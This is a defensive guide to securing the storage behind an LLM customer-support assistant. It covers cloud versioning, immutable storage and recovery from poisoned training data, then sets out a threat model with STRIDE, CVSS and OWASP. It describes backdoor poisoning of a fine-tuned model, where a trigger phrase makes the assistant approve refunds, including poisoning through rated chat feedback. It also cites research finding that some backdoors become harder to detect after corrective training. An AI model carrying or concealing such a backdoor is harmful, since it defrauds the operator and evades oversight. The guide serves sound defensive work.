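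AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* confirms that attackers were using valid credentials and had not found a flaw in S3. AWS says the automatic measures it introduced stopped a high percentage of attempts, but that it can't reliably distinguish an attacker's requests from a customer's. It advised customers to replace long-lived keys, keep recoverable copies, watch for unusual access and block the encryption option if they didn't need it.

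In April 2026, AWS began turning the option off by default. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), the change covers all new buckets, but existing buckets only in accounts with no files encrypted this way. Even with the option off, an intruder could encrypt a file on their own computer and upload it over the original, so the retailer would still need earlier copies.

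### Versioning and soft deletion

Versioning keeps the earlier copy when someone overwrites or deletes a file. If an intruder replaced the returns policy in a versioned S3 bucket, S3 would store the false policy as a new version and keep the real one. If the intruder deleted the policy, S3 would hide it behind a "delete marker", and staff could still recover it. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* states that versioning is off by default and that customers pay to store every version as a whole file.

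An intruder who can only upload files can't remove old versions. Someone with permission to delete individual versions can, and so can someone who can change lifecycle rules, because a rule can make S3 delete old versions. AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects* suggests explicitly denying both permissions in the bucket's policy. An intruder who can change the versioning setting can suspend versioning, which leaves existing versions in place but ends protection against later changes. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains that the bucket's owner can require a second form of authentication before anyone deletes a version or changes this setting, so a stolen key alone would not be enough for either.

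Soft deletion keeps deleted files recoverable for a set time. Google Cloud keeps them for seven days by default and 90 at most. Azure customers can choose any period from 1 to 365 days, and Azure also keeps the earlier state of overwritten files during that time.

An intruder who can change the storage settings can turn soft deletion off. On both services, files already deleted by then stay recoverable for the original period. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* explains this for its own service. To delete files permanently, the intruder would therefore have to change the setting first, which should leave an entry in the settings log.

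On Azure, soft deletion of files doesn't protect them if someone deletes the whole container or storage account, though containers have their own soft-deletion setting. According to Microsoft's *Data protection overview*, a deleted account may be recoverable for 14 days if nobody has created another with the same name. Versioning is unavailable for Data Lake Storage, Azure's storage for large-scale analytics, so a team that keeps its training corpus there needs to back it up another way.

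Microsoft warns that intruders may also use soft deletion to hide malicious files, by uploading them, deleting them and restoring them later. Staff cleaning up after an intrusion should therefore check the deleted files too.

### Immutable storage

Immutable storage prevents people from changing or deleting objects for a set period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the two modes of S3's version, Object Lock. In governance mode, anyone with a bypass permission can still delete a locked object. S3's web console sends the bypass instruction automatically, so an intruder using an administrator's account might delete the object without noticing the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the object or shorten the lock, including the account's root user, who has the highest level of access. The only way to delete the object before the lock expires is to delete the whole AWS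 account.

Azure similarly distinguishes between unlocked and locked policies. Someone with enough permissions can shorten or delete an unlocked policy, but Microsoft lets nobody do either to a locked one. Microsoft's overview says unlocked policies prevent deletion, but its page on policies for whole containers warns that unlocked ones "don't provide delete protection". Microsoft recommends using unlocked policies only for short tests, typically under 24 hours.

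In 2025, Storm-0501 deleted its victim's disk snapshots and backup resources as part of a mass deletion. Microsoft reports that when immutability policies and resource locks blocked the deletion of accounts, the group removed several of these protections and continued. The immutability policies it removed were presumably unlocked.

Where the policies held, the group encrypted the data with a new key and deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, which gave the victim a way to get that data back.

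Immutable storage doesn't stop poisoning. S3 locks individual versions of a file, so anyone with write permission can still add a newer one. A training job that reads the newest version would then use the intruder's file, even though the clean version is still locked in storage. The retailer's job should therefore request the approved versions by version number. A locked Azure container can prevent overwriting altogether, but people can still add new poisoned files.

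### Copies in a separate account

The retailer could copy its approved corpus to a second account with different administrators and no shared passwords, because an intruder with full control of one account may have no access to another. To destroy that copy, the intruder would need permission to delete files in the second account, or control of an administrator login that covers both accounts.

An intruder can also make the copies in the second account useless by destroying the encryption key that protects them, if that key is in the first account. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a service that avoids some of these problems by keeping backups in an account that AWS owns, always in compliance mode and for at least seven days. AWS recommends using its own key for the vault, or failing that, a customer's key from a different account.

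If an intruder closed the retailer's main account, the retailer could still reach the vault for a limited time, provided it had already appointed a group of trusted people to approve access from a separate recovery account. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes this arrangement.

| Protection | What lets an intruder defeat it | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
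| Versioning | Permission to delete versions or change lifecycle rules | Programs reading a poisoned newest version |
| Soft deletion | Permission to change the setting before deleting; on Azure, permission to delete the storage account | Loss of files once the recovery period ends |
| Governance mode or an unlocked policy | Permission to bypass the lock or remove the policy | New poisoned files |
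| Compliance mode or a locked policy | On S3, the power to close the AWS account; on Azure, no ordinary permission | New poisoned files |
| Copy in a separate account | Permission to delete in that account, or control of the encryption key | Automatic copying of poisoned files |

### When only poisoned copies remain

Suppose the retailer keeps old versions of its tickets for 30 days. It also has a signed manifest of the approved corpus, but its training job doesn't check the manifest.

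| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A reviewer approves the corpus and signs the manifest |
| 3 March | An intruder replaces 90 tickets, and the 30-day period for the clean versions begins |
| 10 March | The retailer fine-tunes a model on the corpus |
| 2 April | S3 deletes the clean versions |
| 10 April | The retailer fine-tunes another model |
| 20 April | A support worker notices that the assistant approves any refund when a message contains an odd phrase |

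By 20 April, every surviving copy of those 90 tickets is poisoned. Daily backups kept for the same 30 days wouldn't help, because the oldest would date from 21 March. The manifest could still identify the altered tickets, but nobody can rebuild a ticket from its hash.

The retention period has to cover the time it takes to discover the tampering and respond. With a 60-day retention period, the clean versions would have lasted until 2 May. The retailer can't predict how long discovery will take, and the link that exposed Microsoft's AI storage gave strangers write access for almost three years. It would be safer to keep each model's approved corpus for as long as the retailer uses that model or any model built from it. Storing 20,000 tickets should cost very little.

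### Recovery in order

If the retailer had chosen 60 days, it would have 12 days left on 20 April to save the clean tickets. It would first need to contain the intruder's access. AWS suggests checking whether the organisation still controls its account and whether anyone else can still get in. Cancelling one stolen key may not be enough. Storm-0501, for example, set up its own trusted sign-in domain, which let it impersonate almost any user.

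Staff should also pause training, index updates and automatic copying to stop the bad files spreading. They need to suspend any lifecycle rule that would delete the clean versions on 2 May. If the bucket uses Object Lock, they can protect those versions with a legal hold, which has no end date. Anyone with the relevant permission can remove the hold, so staff must first secure any accounts that the intruder might still control.

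Next, they should copy the logs to an account the intruder can't reach, before any entries expire. They can then date the first bad write. Comparing the tickets with the manifest identifies the 90 altered ones, and the version history shows that someone replaced them on 3 March. The object-level log may show what else the same identity changed. If that identity had also uploaded files in February, the corpus the reviewer approved on 1 March would be suspect too.

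The retailer should restore the last approved version, which may be much older than the latest backup. Since AWS warns that backups, credentials and infrastructure may all be unsafe after a destructive attack, staff could restore the files to a new account and check them against the manifest. Staff would leave out any tickets the intruder added, since those would not be on the manifest. They would have to review genuine tickets that arrived after 1 March before adding them back.

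They should then rebuild the search indexes from the restored documents instead of relying on a routine update. AWS also advises investigators to look for changes to the application's code and prompts, and for missing guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. The retailer should make these checks before the assistant resumes answering customers.

Finally, staff need to find every model trained since 3 March, in this case the models of 10 March and 10 April. NSA points out that bad data can also compromise models built on an affected model. If the April model started from the March model's parameters, it could have inherited the backdoor even if its own training tickets had been clean.

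### Repairing a trained model

Restoring the corpus doesn't repair either model, because training has already changed the parameters and nobody can simply remove the effect of the 90 tickets from them.

The quickest remedy is to go back to an earlier model. If the retailer had kept a model it fine-tuned in February, before the first known bad write, staff could put it back into service the same day. They would need to check its hash, in case the intruder had replaced the model file too. The assistant would lose whatever it had learned since February, but it would still look up current policies in the reference documents.

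Retraining takes longer but lets the retailer keep the newer genuine tickets. It should start from the original supplier's model, or from a checkpoint that predates the poisoning, and use only reviewed data. The poisoned tickets must be removed, not just diluted with clean ones, because extra clean data strengthened the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Retraining on 20,000 tickets is a modest job, but a company that discovers poison in its pretraining data might have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, and everything after it.

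The third option is to train the unwanted behaviour out of the existing model. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened their backdoors with corrective examples, but they knew exactly what they were trying to remove. More general training is less reliable, as Hu's and Hubinger's teams found with the backdoors they planted. When Hubinger and colleagues trained their models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

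The retailer would be better placed than most, because the 90 altered tickets reveal the trigger phrase. It could block messages containing the phrase while it retrained, then use the phrase to test the new model. This is a good reason to keep the poisoned tickets, in a store that no training job can read. But staff might have missed a second trigger, and a model that passes tests for the first could still respond to the second. For a small fine-tuned model, reverting or retraining is therefore safer than trying to remove the behaviour.

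### Backups and stolen data

A backup can't undo disclosure. Storm-0501 copied its victim's data before deleting it, so even a complete restoration would have left the group with the stolen files and a way to demand money.

Backups also give intruders more copies to steal, such as the employees' backups in the storage that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed. Old versions can leak details that staff thought they had removed. If the retailer's cleaning job deleted addresses from tickets by overwriting the files, a versioned bucket would still hold the originals. The retailer should restrict read access to old versions and backups as strictly as access to the live data, and delete those copies when it no longer needs them.

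### Locked copies and requests for deletion

Deleting old copies conflicts with keeping them for recovery, especially when they are immutable. In many situations, for instance, European Union law lets people require a company to erase their personal data. If the retailer locked its tickets in compliance mode for a year and a customer asked for deletion a week later, nobody at the company could remove that customer's tickets from the locked copy without closing the AWS account.

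The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to mask personal details before locking the data. The retailer could lock the masked corpus for a long time and the original tickets for a much shorter time. Masking is imperfect, so this doesn't remove the conflict entirely.

Another common approach is to delete the live data promptly, let the backup expire on a fixed schedule, and use it only for recovery until then. Google Cloud does this with its customers' deleted data. Deletion from its active systems typically takes about two months, and its long-term backups can keep data for up to 180 days. Whether a regulator would accept a similar delay depends on the law and the company's reasons for it, so the retailer should get legal advice before choosing a lock period it can't shorten.

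A company can also encrypt each customer's records under a separate key and destroy the key when that customer asks for deletion. This works even on locked files, but only if no copy of the key survives. On Azure, the 90-day recovery period that helped Storm-0501's victim would delay the key's permanent deletion. The retailer would also have to manage and protect thousands of keys.

Whichever method it uses, the retailer needs a list of the ticket numbers it has agreed to delete, stored separately from the backup. Restoring the corpus of 1 March would bring back every ticket deleted since then, so staff would have to delete those tickets again and sign a new manifest before training. Reverting to February's model raises a similar problem, because the model may have memorised tickets that customers have since asked the retailer to erase.

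## How is a complete threat model written for one application?

No company has the resources to apply every control to every store, so a threat model records which threats matter most, who handles each one, and which risks the company accepts. A team could start from one of several published models, but these treat stored data very differently, and copying the wrong one could leave out the team's training bucket.

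### Stored data in three published models

Microsoft's *Security planning for LLM-based applications* is a plan for Retail-mart, a fictional retailer whose chatbot helps customers find products. It lists seven threats: prompt injection, model theft, denial of service, insecure output handling, supply chain vulnerabilities, over-reliance and information disclosure. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes an earlier OWASP list that includes all seven, as well as training data poisoning. Microsoft's plan mentions poisoning only among its countermeasures, such as testing supplied data for signs of it.

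The assets the plan lists as affected by each threat are services, models and the customer's browser, never a data store. Its table of data flows starts when a customer enters a question, so no row covers product data entering the search index. Retail-mart's use of an already trained GPT-3.5 model is a fair reason to give poisoning less attention, but the plan should still cover the index because anyone who altered it could change what the chatbot tells customers.

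Microsoft's flow table is still worth copying in one respect, because it records for every flow how sensitive the data is, how the sender proves its identity and what authorises the request.

*Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) combines STRIDE with the rating method DREAD and applies them to LLM-Doctor, an assistant for doctors. The paper explains how attackers can poison web datasets, but its threat model has no entry for poisoning. Its tampering category covers only changes to the model's input, such as prompt injection. The paper covers only applications that call another company's model, much as the AI Village's threat model did, so a company that fine-tunes a model would have to add its own training data to the threat model.

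*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, contains the closest match to the retailer's situation. It applies STRIDE to four scenarios, including an LLM application in the cloud. One entry covers an insider or intruder who manipulates private data stored in the cloud for fine-tuning or RAG. Another covers users who poison the model through its feedback feature.

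| Threat in the cloud scenario | Severity score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The model reveals sensitive data | 6.5 |
| An insider misuses privileged access | 6.3 |
| Someone manipulates stored fine-tuning or RAG data | 6.0 or 6.2, depending on the attack |
| Users poison the model through feedback | 5.4 |
| Missing or altered logs hide an attacker's actions | 5.0 or 5.5, depending on the attack |

Putting fine-tuning and RAG data in one entry hides a difference in recovery, because restoring the files doesn't repair a model already trained on them. The 47 defences that Moia and colleagues list include an incident response plan but no backups. A team that worked only from that list could have good access rules but no copy of its data to restore.

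### How DREAD and CVSS produce a score

DREAD rates a threat on five factors: damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker could find the weakness). The team usually gives each factor a number and takes the average. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) traces the method to Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team and to a 2003 book. DREAD complements STRIDE, which sorts threats by type but does not rank them.

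The numbers depend heavily on who chooses them. Shostack + Friends Blog points out that nobody has defined the difference between a 6 and a 7 for damage, so two people can rate the same threat differently. In the mailing-list discussion *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Shostack (2019) describes colleagues bargaining over a score that falls just above a threshold. For example, ratings of 9, 8, 8, 8 and 7 average 8.0. If the company treats 8 as critical, arguing the last rating down to 6 lowers the average to 7.8 without any change to the system.

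Microsoft abandoned DREAD over concerns that it was subjective, according to EC-Council's *What Is the DREAD Model?* (2022), though other organisations still use it. Tete avoids false precision by using words such as "high" and "medium", but rates only damage, reproducibility and exploitability. Denial of service is the only threat Tete rates high on all three. Including the number of affected users might have moved information disclosure closer to denial of service.

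The scores in Moia and colleagues' cloud scenario come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. An analyst using version 3.1 makes eight choices, and each has a fixed numerical effect. If the damage stays within the part of the system that the attacker exploited, the basic calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

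Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

AV is where the attacker can attack from, AC is how complex the attack is, PR is which privileges the attacker needs, and UI is whether the attack needs another person to do something. C, I and A are the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high.

Suppose someone with an ordinary staff account overwrites the retailer's returns policy over the internet. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.835. High damage to integrity counts as 0.56, and confidentiality and availability count as zero, so the impact is about 3.595. The total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5 and falls in the "medium" band.

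If the same person copied all the chat logs instead, the 0.56 would move from integrity to confidentiality and the score would still be 6.5. The retailer could restore the policy within the hour but could never undo the disclosure of the logs. CVSS's base score doesn't reflect that difference, or how long the damage might go unnoticed.

One debatable choice can also change the score considerably. Before considering any particular scenario, Moia and colleagues gave training data poisoning a score of 4.2, partly because they rated its damage to integrity as low. Changing only that rating to high would raise the score to 5.9. They acknowledge that their scores are interpretations, "serving as references rather than exact measurements".

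They also rated the same threat "high" using the OWASP Risk Rating. In this method, the analyst estimates how likely the defender is to detect an attack and whether anyone could trace it to a person. Both estimates are useful for stored data, although the analyst has to guess them. Moia and colleagues left out the method's business-impact ratings, which differ from one company to another, so the retailer would need to supply its own.

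All the scores in the table above are medium, and the lowest and highest are only 1.5 points apart. The retailer could use them to check whether it had overlooked a threat, but they are too close together for it to decide which threat to address first.

### General checklists and LLM-specific lists

A team can look for threats with a general checklist such as STRIDE or with a list made for LLMs. STRIDE covers every store and flow, so a team that applied it carefully to the retailer's diagram would consider all the buckets. However, the team could miss the threat from a customer who rates bad answers highly, because that customer uses a normal feature with a valid account and the application itself writes the log. Nobody makes an unauthorised change that the team would recognise as tampering.

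*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) lists eight prompts for the LLM part of a system, including prompt injection, over-reliance and "training issues", which covers poisoned data. Shostack says STRIDE should still apply to the whole system, but argues that a single-purpose tool can serve its purpose better. The list is for people who call a model and deliberately leaves out threats to those who train one. Shostack says that these readers can't change the training data but can consider it when choosing a model. The retailer controls its own fine-tuning data, so it would need more than this list.

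OWASP's list covers more of the retailer's case. The 2026 edition ranks sensitive information disclosure second, data and model poisoning fifth, and weaknesses in vector indexes ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's separate guide to data security covers training sets, prompts and model outputs.

For the first time, the OWASP LLM Top 10 project compared its members' opinions with incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The members' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

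Prompt injection ranked first, but would have dropped out of the top ten if only incidents had counted. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. The low count could also mean that the risk is smaller than members think. Opinion and incidents agreed closely on information disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

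Public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many people use. If someone poisoned the retailer's private corpus with a stolen key, there would be no product to fix, so there would probably be no database entry. Poisoning's fifth place is therefore a reason to include it in a threat model, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone poisons a private bucket.

The retailer's team can sensibly use both kinds of checklist, first applying STRIDE to each bucket and flow, then going through OWASP's list for any threats they missed. Shostack criticises OWASP's list for including several entries that are really cases of information disclosure. That overlap would make it harder to sort threats into categories, but it does little harm in a final check.

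### The assistant and its trust boundaries

The threat model below covers the retailer's support assistant, which runs on AWS and keeps fine-tuning examples, reference documents and chat logs in three separate buckets. The figures in the table are illustrative, and a real team would replace them with its own.

| Part of the design | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 20,000 |
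| Reference documents | 400 |
| Conversations with customers | 1,000 a day |
| Time the retailer keeps chat logs | 90 days, so about 90,000 conversations |
| Conversations added to the fine-tuning examples | 2,000 every three months |
| Refunds the assistant can issue without a person | $50 each, $2,000 a day in total |

The fine-tuning examples began as old support tickets, which an outside company labelled. A cleaning job removed personal details and put the tickets in a staging area. After a second engineer approved them, a copying program moved them to the fine-tuning bucket. Every three months, the training job reads that bucket and produces a new model.

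Staff who manage the retailer's policies submit new versions of the reference documents. Another copying program puts approved versions in the document bucket. The indexing job then reads them and updates the vector index.

Customers sign in before asking a question. The application finds relevant passages in the index, looks up the customer's order and sends both to the model with the question. It then returns the answer and saves the conversation in the chat-log bucket, along with any rating from the customer. Every three months, a selection job picks 2,000 highly rated conversations from the logs and sends them to the cleaning job, so customers' words and the assistant's answers become training data.

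Data crosses a trust boundary when a customer's message enters the application and when the labelling company returns its work. Another boundary lies between the staff who submit documents and the bucket the assistant reads. The team should also draw one between the cleaning job and the chat logs, which contain customers' words.

The storage administrators need a boundary around them too, because they can change the access rules for all three buckets.

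AWS recommends writing down assumptions and the reasons for design decisions along with the diagram. This team assumes that the supplier's original model contains no backdoor and that no two employees will conspire to approve a bad file. It can't prove either assumption, so it should record both as remaining risks.

### Three threat statements

Applying STRIDE's six threat types to three buckets gives 18 combinations to consider, not counting the flows between the buckets. A full model might have dozens of threat statements. The three here cover poisoning, document tampering and disclosure, and each follows AWS's order from attacker to harmed asset.

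For poisoning, the team starts with a customer because this attacker needs no access to the storage:

A person with many customer accounts can steer the assistant into granting improper refunds and rate those conversations highly. The selection job then adds the conversations to the training data, and the next model learns to approve refunds whenever a message contains a chosen phrase. This attack harms the integrity of both the fine-tuning examples and the model.

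The tampering statement concerns someone who already has a foothold in the company:

An intruder who steals a key with write access to the document bucket can replace the returns policy. This harms the integrity of the reference documents and the vector index, and leads the assistant to promise and issue refunds that the retailer does not owe.

For disclosure, the team chose the store with the most personal data:

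An outsider with a support analyst's leaked key can copy the chat logs, which exposes customers' names, addresses and complaints and breaches the logs' confidentiality.

Each statement describes only one route. An intruder could also use an engineer's stolen key to poison the fine-tuning bucket directly, and customers' details could leak through the model's answers. The team would write separate statements for those routes, because a limit on how many conversations each customer can contribute would not stop an intruder with a stolen key.

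### Controls, owners and tests

The retailer adds a means of recovery to the preventive and detective controls that AWS recommends, because some attacks will get past both.

| | Poisoning through chat logs | Document tampering | Chat-log disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Take at most two conversations per customer account (illustrative), and only from accounts with a delivered order | Let only the copying program write to the bucket, after a second person approves the change | Give read access only to named roles, require a separately managed encryption key, and block public access |
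| Detection | Read a random sample of each new batch before approving it | Check a signed manifest before each index update, and ask the assistant test questions every hour (illustrative) | Log every read, and send an alert when one identity reads over 500 conversations in an hour (illustrative) |
| Recovery | Return to the previous model and retrain without the suspect conversations | Restore the approved version, rebuild the index and contact affected customers | Cancel the key, identify the affected customers from the logs and warn them |
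| Owner | Lead machine-learning engineer | Head of returns policy | Head of customer support |
| Test | Plant marked conversations in a copy of the logs | Try to change "30 days" to "90 days" in a test bucket | Download invented conversations with a test key |

The owners are the people who work most closely with each data store, and the security team helps them. For example, the head of returns policy can tell at once whether a 90-day limit is genuine, while a security engineer would have to ask.

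The limit of two conversations per account makes poisoning harder. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to change GPT-3.5-turbo's behaviour at ordinary training settings. Submitting that many here would take 25 to 45 accounts, each with a real order. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the study used a different model and a different backdoor.

Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 20 poisoned examples at a high learning rate, so the retailer chooses a review sample large enough to be likely to include at least one of 20. If 20 of the 2,000 new conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of doing so. If each conversation takes a minute to read, the review takes five hours every three months. The reviewer must also recognise a poisoned conversation, so the retailer asks them to compare each refund with its order record instead of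 judging whether the text looks natural.

To test these controls, a security tester plants 50 conversations from ten test accounts in a copy of the logs (both figures are illustrative). Each contains a harmless marker phrase and a refund with no matching order. The limit should let at most 20 through, and the reviewer should notice at least one of them. The tester then deletes the copy so none of the planted text reaches a real training run.

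In the document test, the tester first uses an ordinary employee's role to try to overwrite a policy in a test bucket, and the storage service should block the attempt. An administrator then makes the same change, and the manifest check should stop the index update. Finally, the tester inserts a false passage directly into a test index. The manifest of documents can't detect this, but the hourly questions should reveal it.

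At 1,000 conversations a day, about 42 take place in an average hour, and only some concern returns. If the hourly questions work, the retailer will have a short list of customers to contact and will mark those conversations so that the selection job ignores them.

Detecting disclosure is harder, because support staff have good reasons to read chat logs. An intruder who knew about the 500-conversation alert could read 400 an hour and copy the whole 90-day log in a little over nine days. The retailer also needs a daily limit, and a separate limit for the selection job, which has to read far more than a person. During the test, the alert should reach someone who can cancel the key, and that person should be able to list every conversation the tester downloaded.

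Restricting each role's access helps against all three threats. AWS suggests using such overlaps to set priorities, since one well-made control can reduce several risks. The refund limits help against poisoning and document tampering. An ordinary program enforces them outside the model, so a poisoned model can't bypass them. This follows the advice in OWASP's 2026 list, quoted by Invicti, to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage.

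Jedrzejewski and colleagues note that there is no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. The retailer can't get a score that shows its model is complete, so passing these tests is the best evidence it has that the controls work. AWS similarly uses its threat models to write automated tests and decide what penetration testers should attack.

### Ranking the threats

The team ranks the threats by comparing what the attacker needs, how soon someone would notice and whether the retailer could undo the damage. It doesn't use DREAD or CVSS scores because it would still have to argue about what they left out. The ranks are illustrative judgements for this application.

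| Threat | What the attacker needs | When someone would probably notice | Can the retailer undo it? | Rank now | Rank if chat logs are not reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-log disclosure | One leaked key | Within hours if the alert works, otherwise perhaps never | No | 1 | 1 |
| Poisoning | Many customer accounts and some patience | Possibly months after training | Yes, by replacing the model | 2 | 3 |
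| Document tampering | A key that can write to the bucket | Within about an hour | Yes, by restoring the file and index | 3 | 2 |

Disclosure comes first because it cannot be undone and because similar incidents have happened many times. Strangers could open the chat logs of 302.ai and Chat & Ask AI, and Truffle Security found thousands of working cloud keys in public datasets. Opinion and incidents also agree in OWASP's ranking, which supports putting disclosure first.

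The order of the other two is less certain. The team puts poisoning ahead because the attacker needs only customer accounts to start, and because the retailer might use a poisoned model for months before anyone typed the trigger phrase. But there are very few public reports of users successfully poisoning a model through feedback. Moia and colleagues also score feedback poisoning lower, at 5.4, than manipulating stored data, which they score at 6.0 at least.

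CVSS gives a similar result for this application. The poisoning attack scores 4.8 because it is complex and depends on the developers choosing the conversations, while overwriting the policy scores 6.5. The team ranks poisoning higher because CVSS leaves out how long a backdoor stays hidden and how much work it takes to replace a model. A team that gave more weight to known attacks could reasonably put document tampering second.

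If the retailer stops reusing chat logs, customers can no longer get text into the training data. To poison it, an attacker would then have to get past the fine-tuning bucket's access rules and the second engineer, or compromise the labelling company. Poisoning falls to third place, while document tampering still requires only one suitable key.

Document tampering would also do less harm, because wrong answers saved during an incident could no longer enter the training data. Disclosure would still rank first but might affect fewer people. If training was the only reason to keep logs for 90 days, the retailer could delete them after 30 (an illustrative choice), which would leave about 30,000 conversations to steal instead of 90,000. The selection job would no longer need to read the logs, so the team could remove the job's role.

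Stopping the reuse wouldn't clean the conversations already in the fine-tuning bucket or change the current model. The retailer would have to review those examples, or remove them and retrain. It would also lose an easy source of new training examples, although staff could write some by hand, and the assistant would still get current policies from the reference documents. Giving up the reuse is probably worthwhile for a retailer if its policies change more often than the way customers ask about them.

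### The risk that remains

Each threat's owner records what the controls leave uncovered, and a senior manager decides whether to accept it. The entries here are illustrative.

| Threat | Risk that remains | Decision | Reopen the decision if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A patient attacker uses many real accounts, or the supplier's original model already contains a backdoor | Accept for six months while the refund limits apply | A reviewer finds a planted conversation, or the retailer changes its model supplier |
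| Document tampering | Two employees approve a false document, or one approves it carelessly | Accept, with a monthly check of policies that affect refunds | The assistant gives a wrong answer on a test question |
| Chat-log disclosure | An authorised analyst copies conversations slowly, or an intruder copies many before the alert | Reduce further by masking addresses and keeping logs for less time | Anyone finds a company key in public, or a supplier reports a breach |

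The refund limits let the retailer estimate part of this risk in dollars. For example, if a backdoor went unnoticed for 30 days and the attacker claimed the full $2,000 every day, the direct loss would be $60,000. The finance director could accept that risk or lower the daily limit to $500, which would reduce the maximum loss to $15,000 but send more genuine refunds to staff. No similar limit applies to the chat logs, because the harm to a customer whose address and complaint become public doesn't depend on how much the retailer spends.

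The record should also include the assumptions the team couldn't check. If the retailer later discovered that its model supplier stored customers' prompts, the chat logs would exist in a bucket the retailer didn't control, and the disclosure entry would be wrong even though the retailer's storage hadn't changed. The team should review the threat model whenever the assistant gains an action it can take on its own. If developers let it change delivery addresses, for example, an attacker could redirect expensive orders, and the $2,000 daily limit on refunds would no longer cap the loss.
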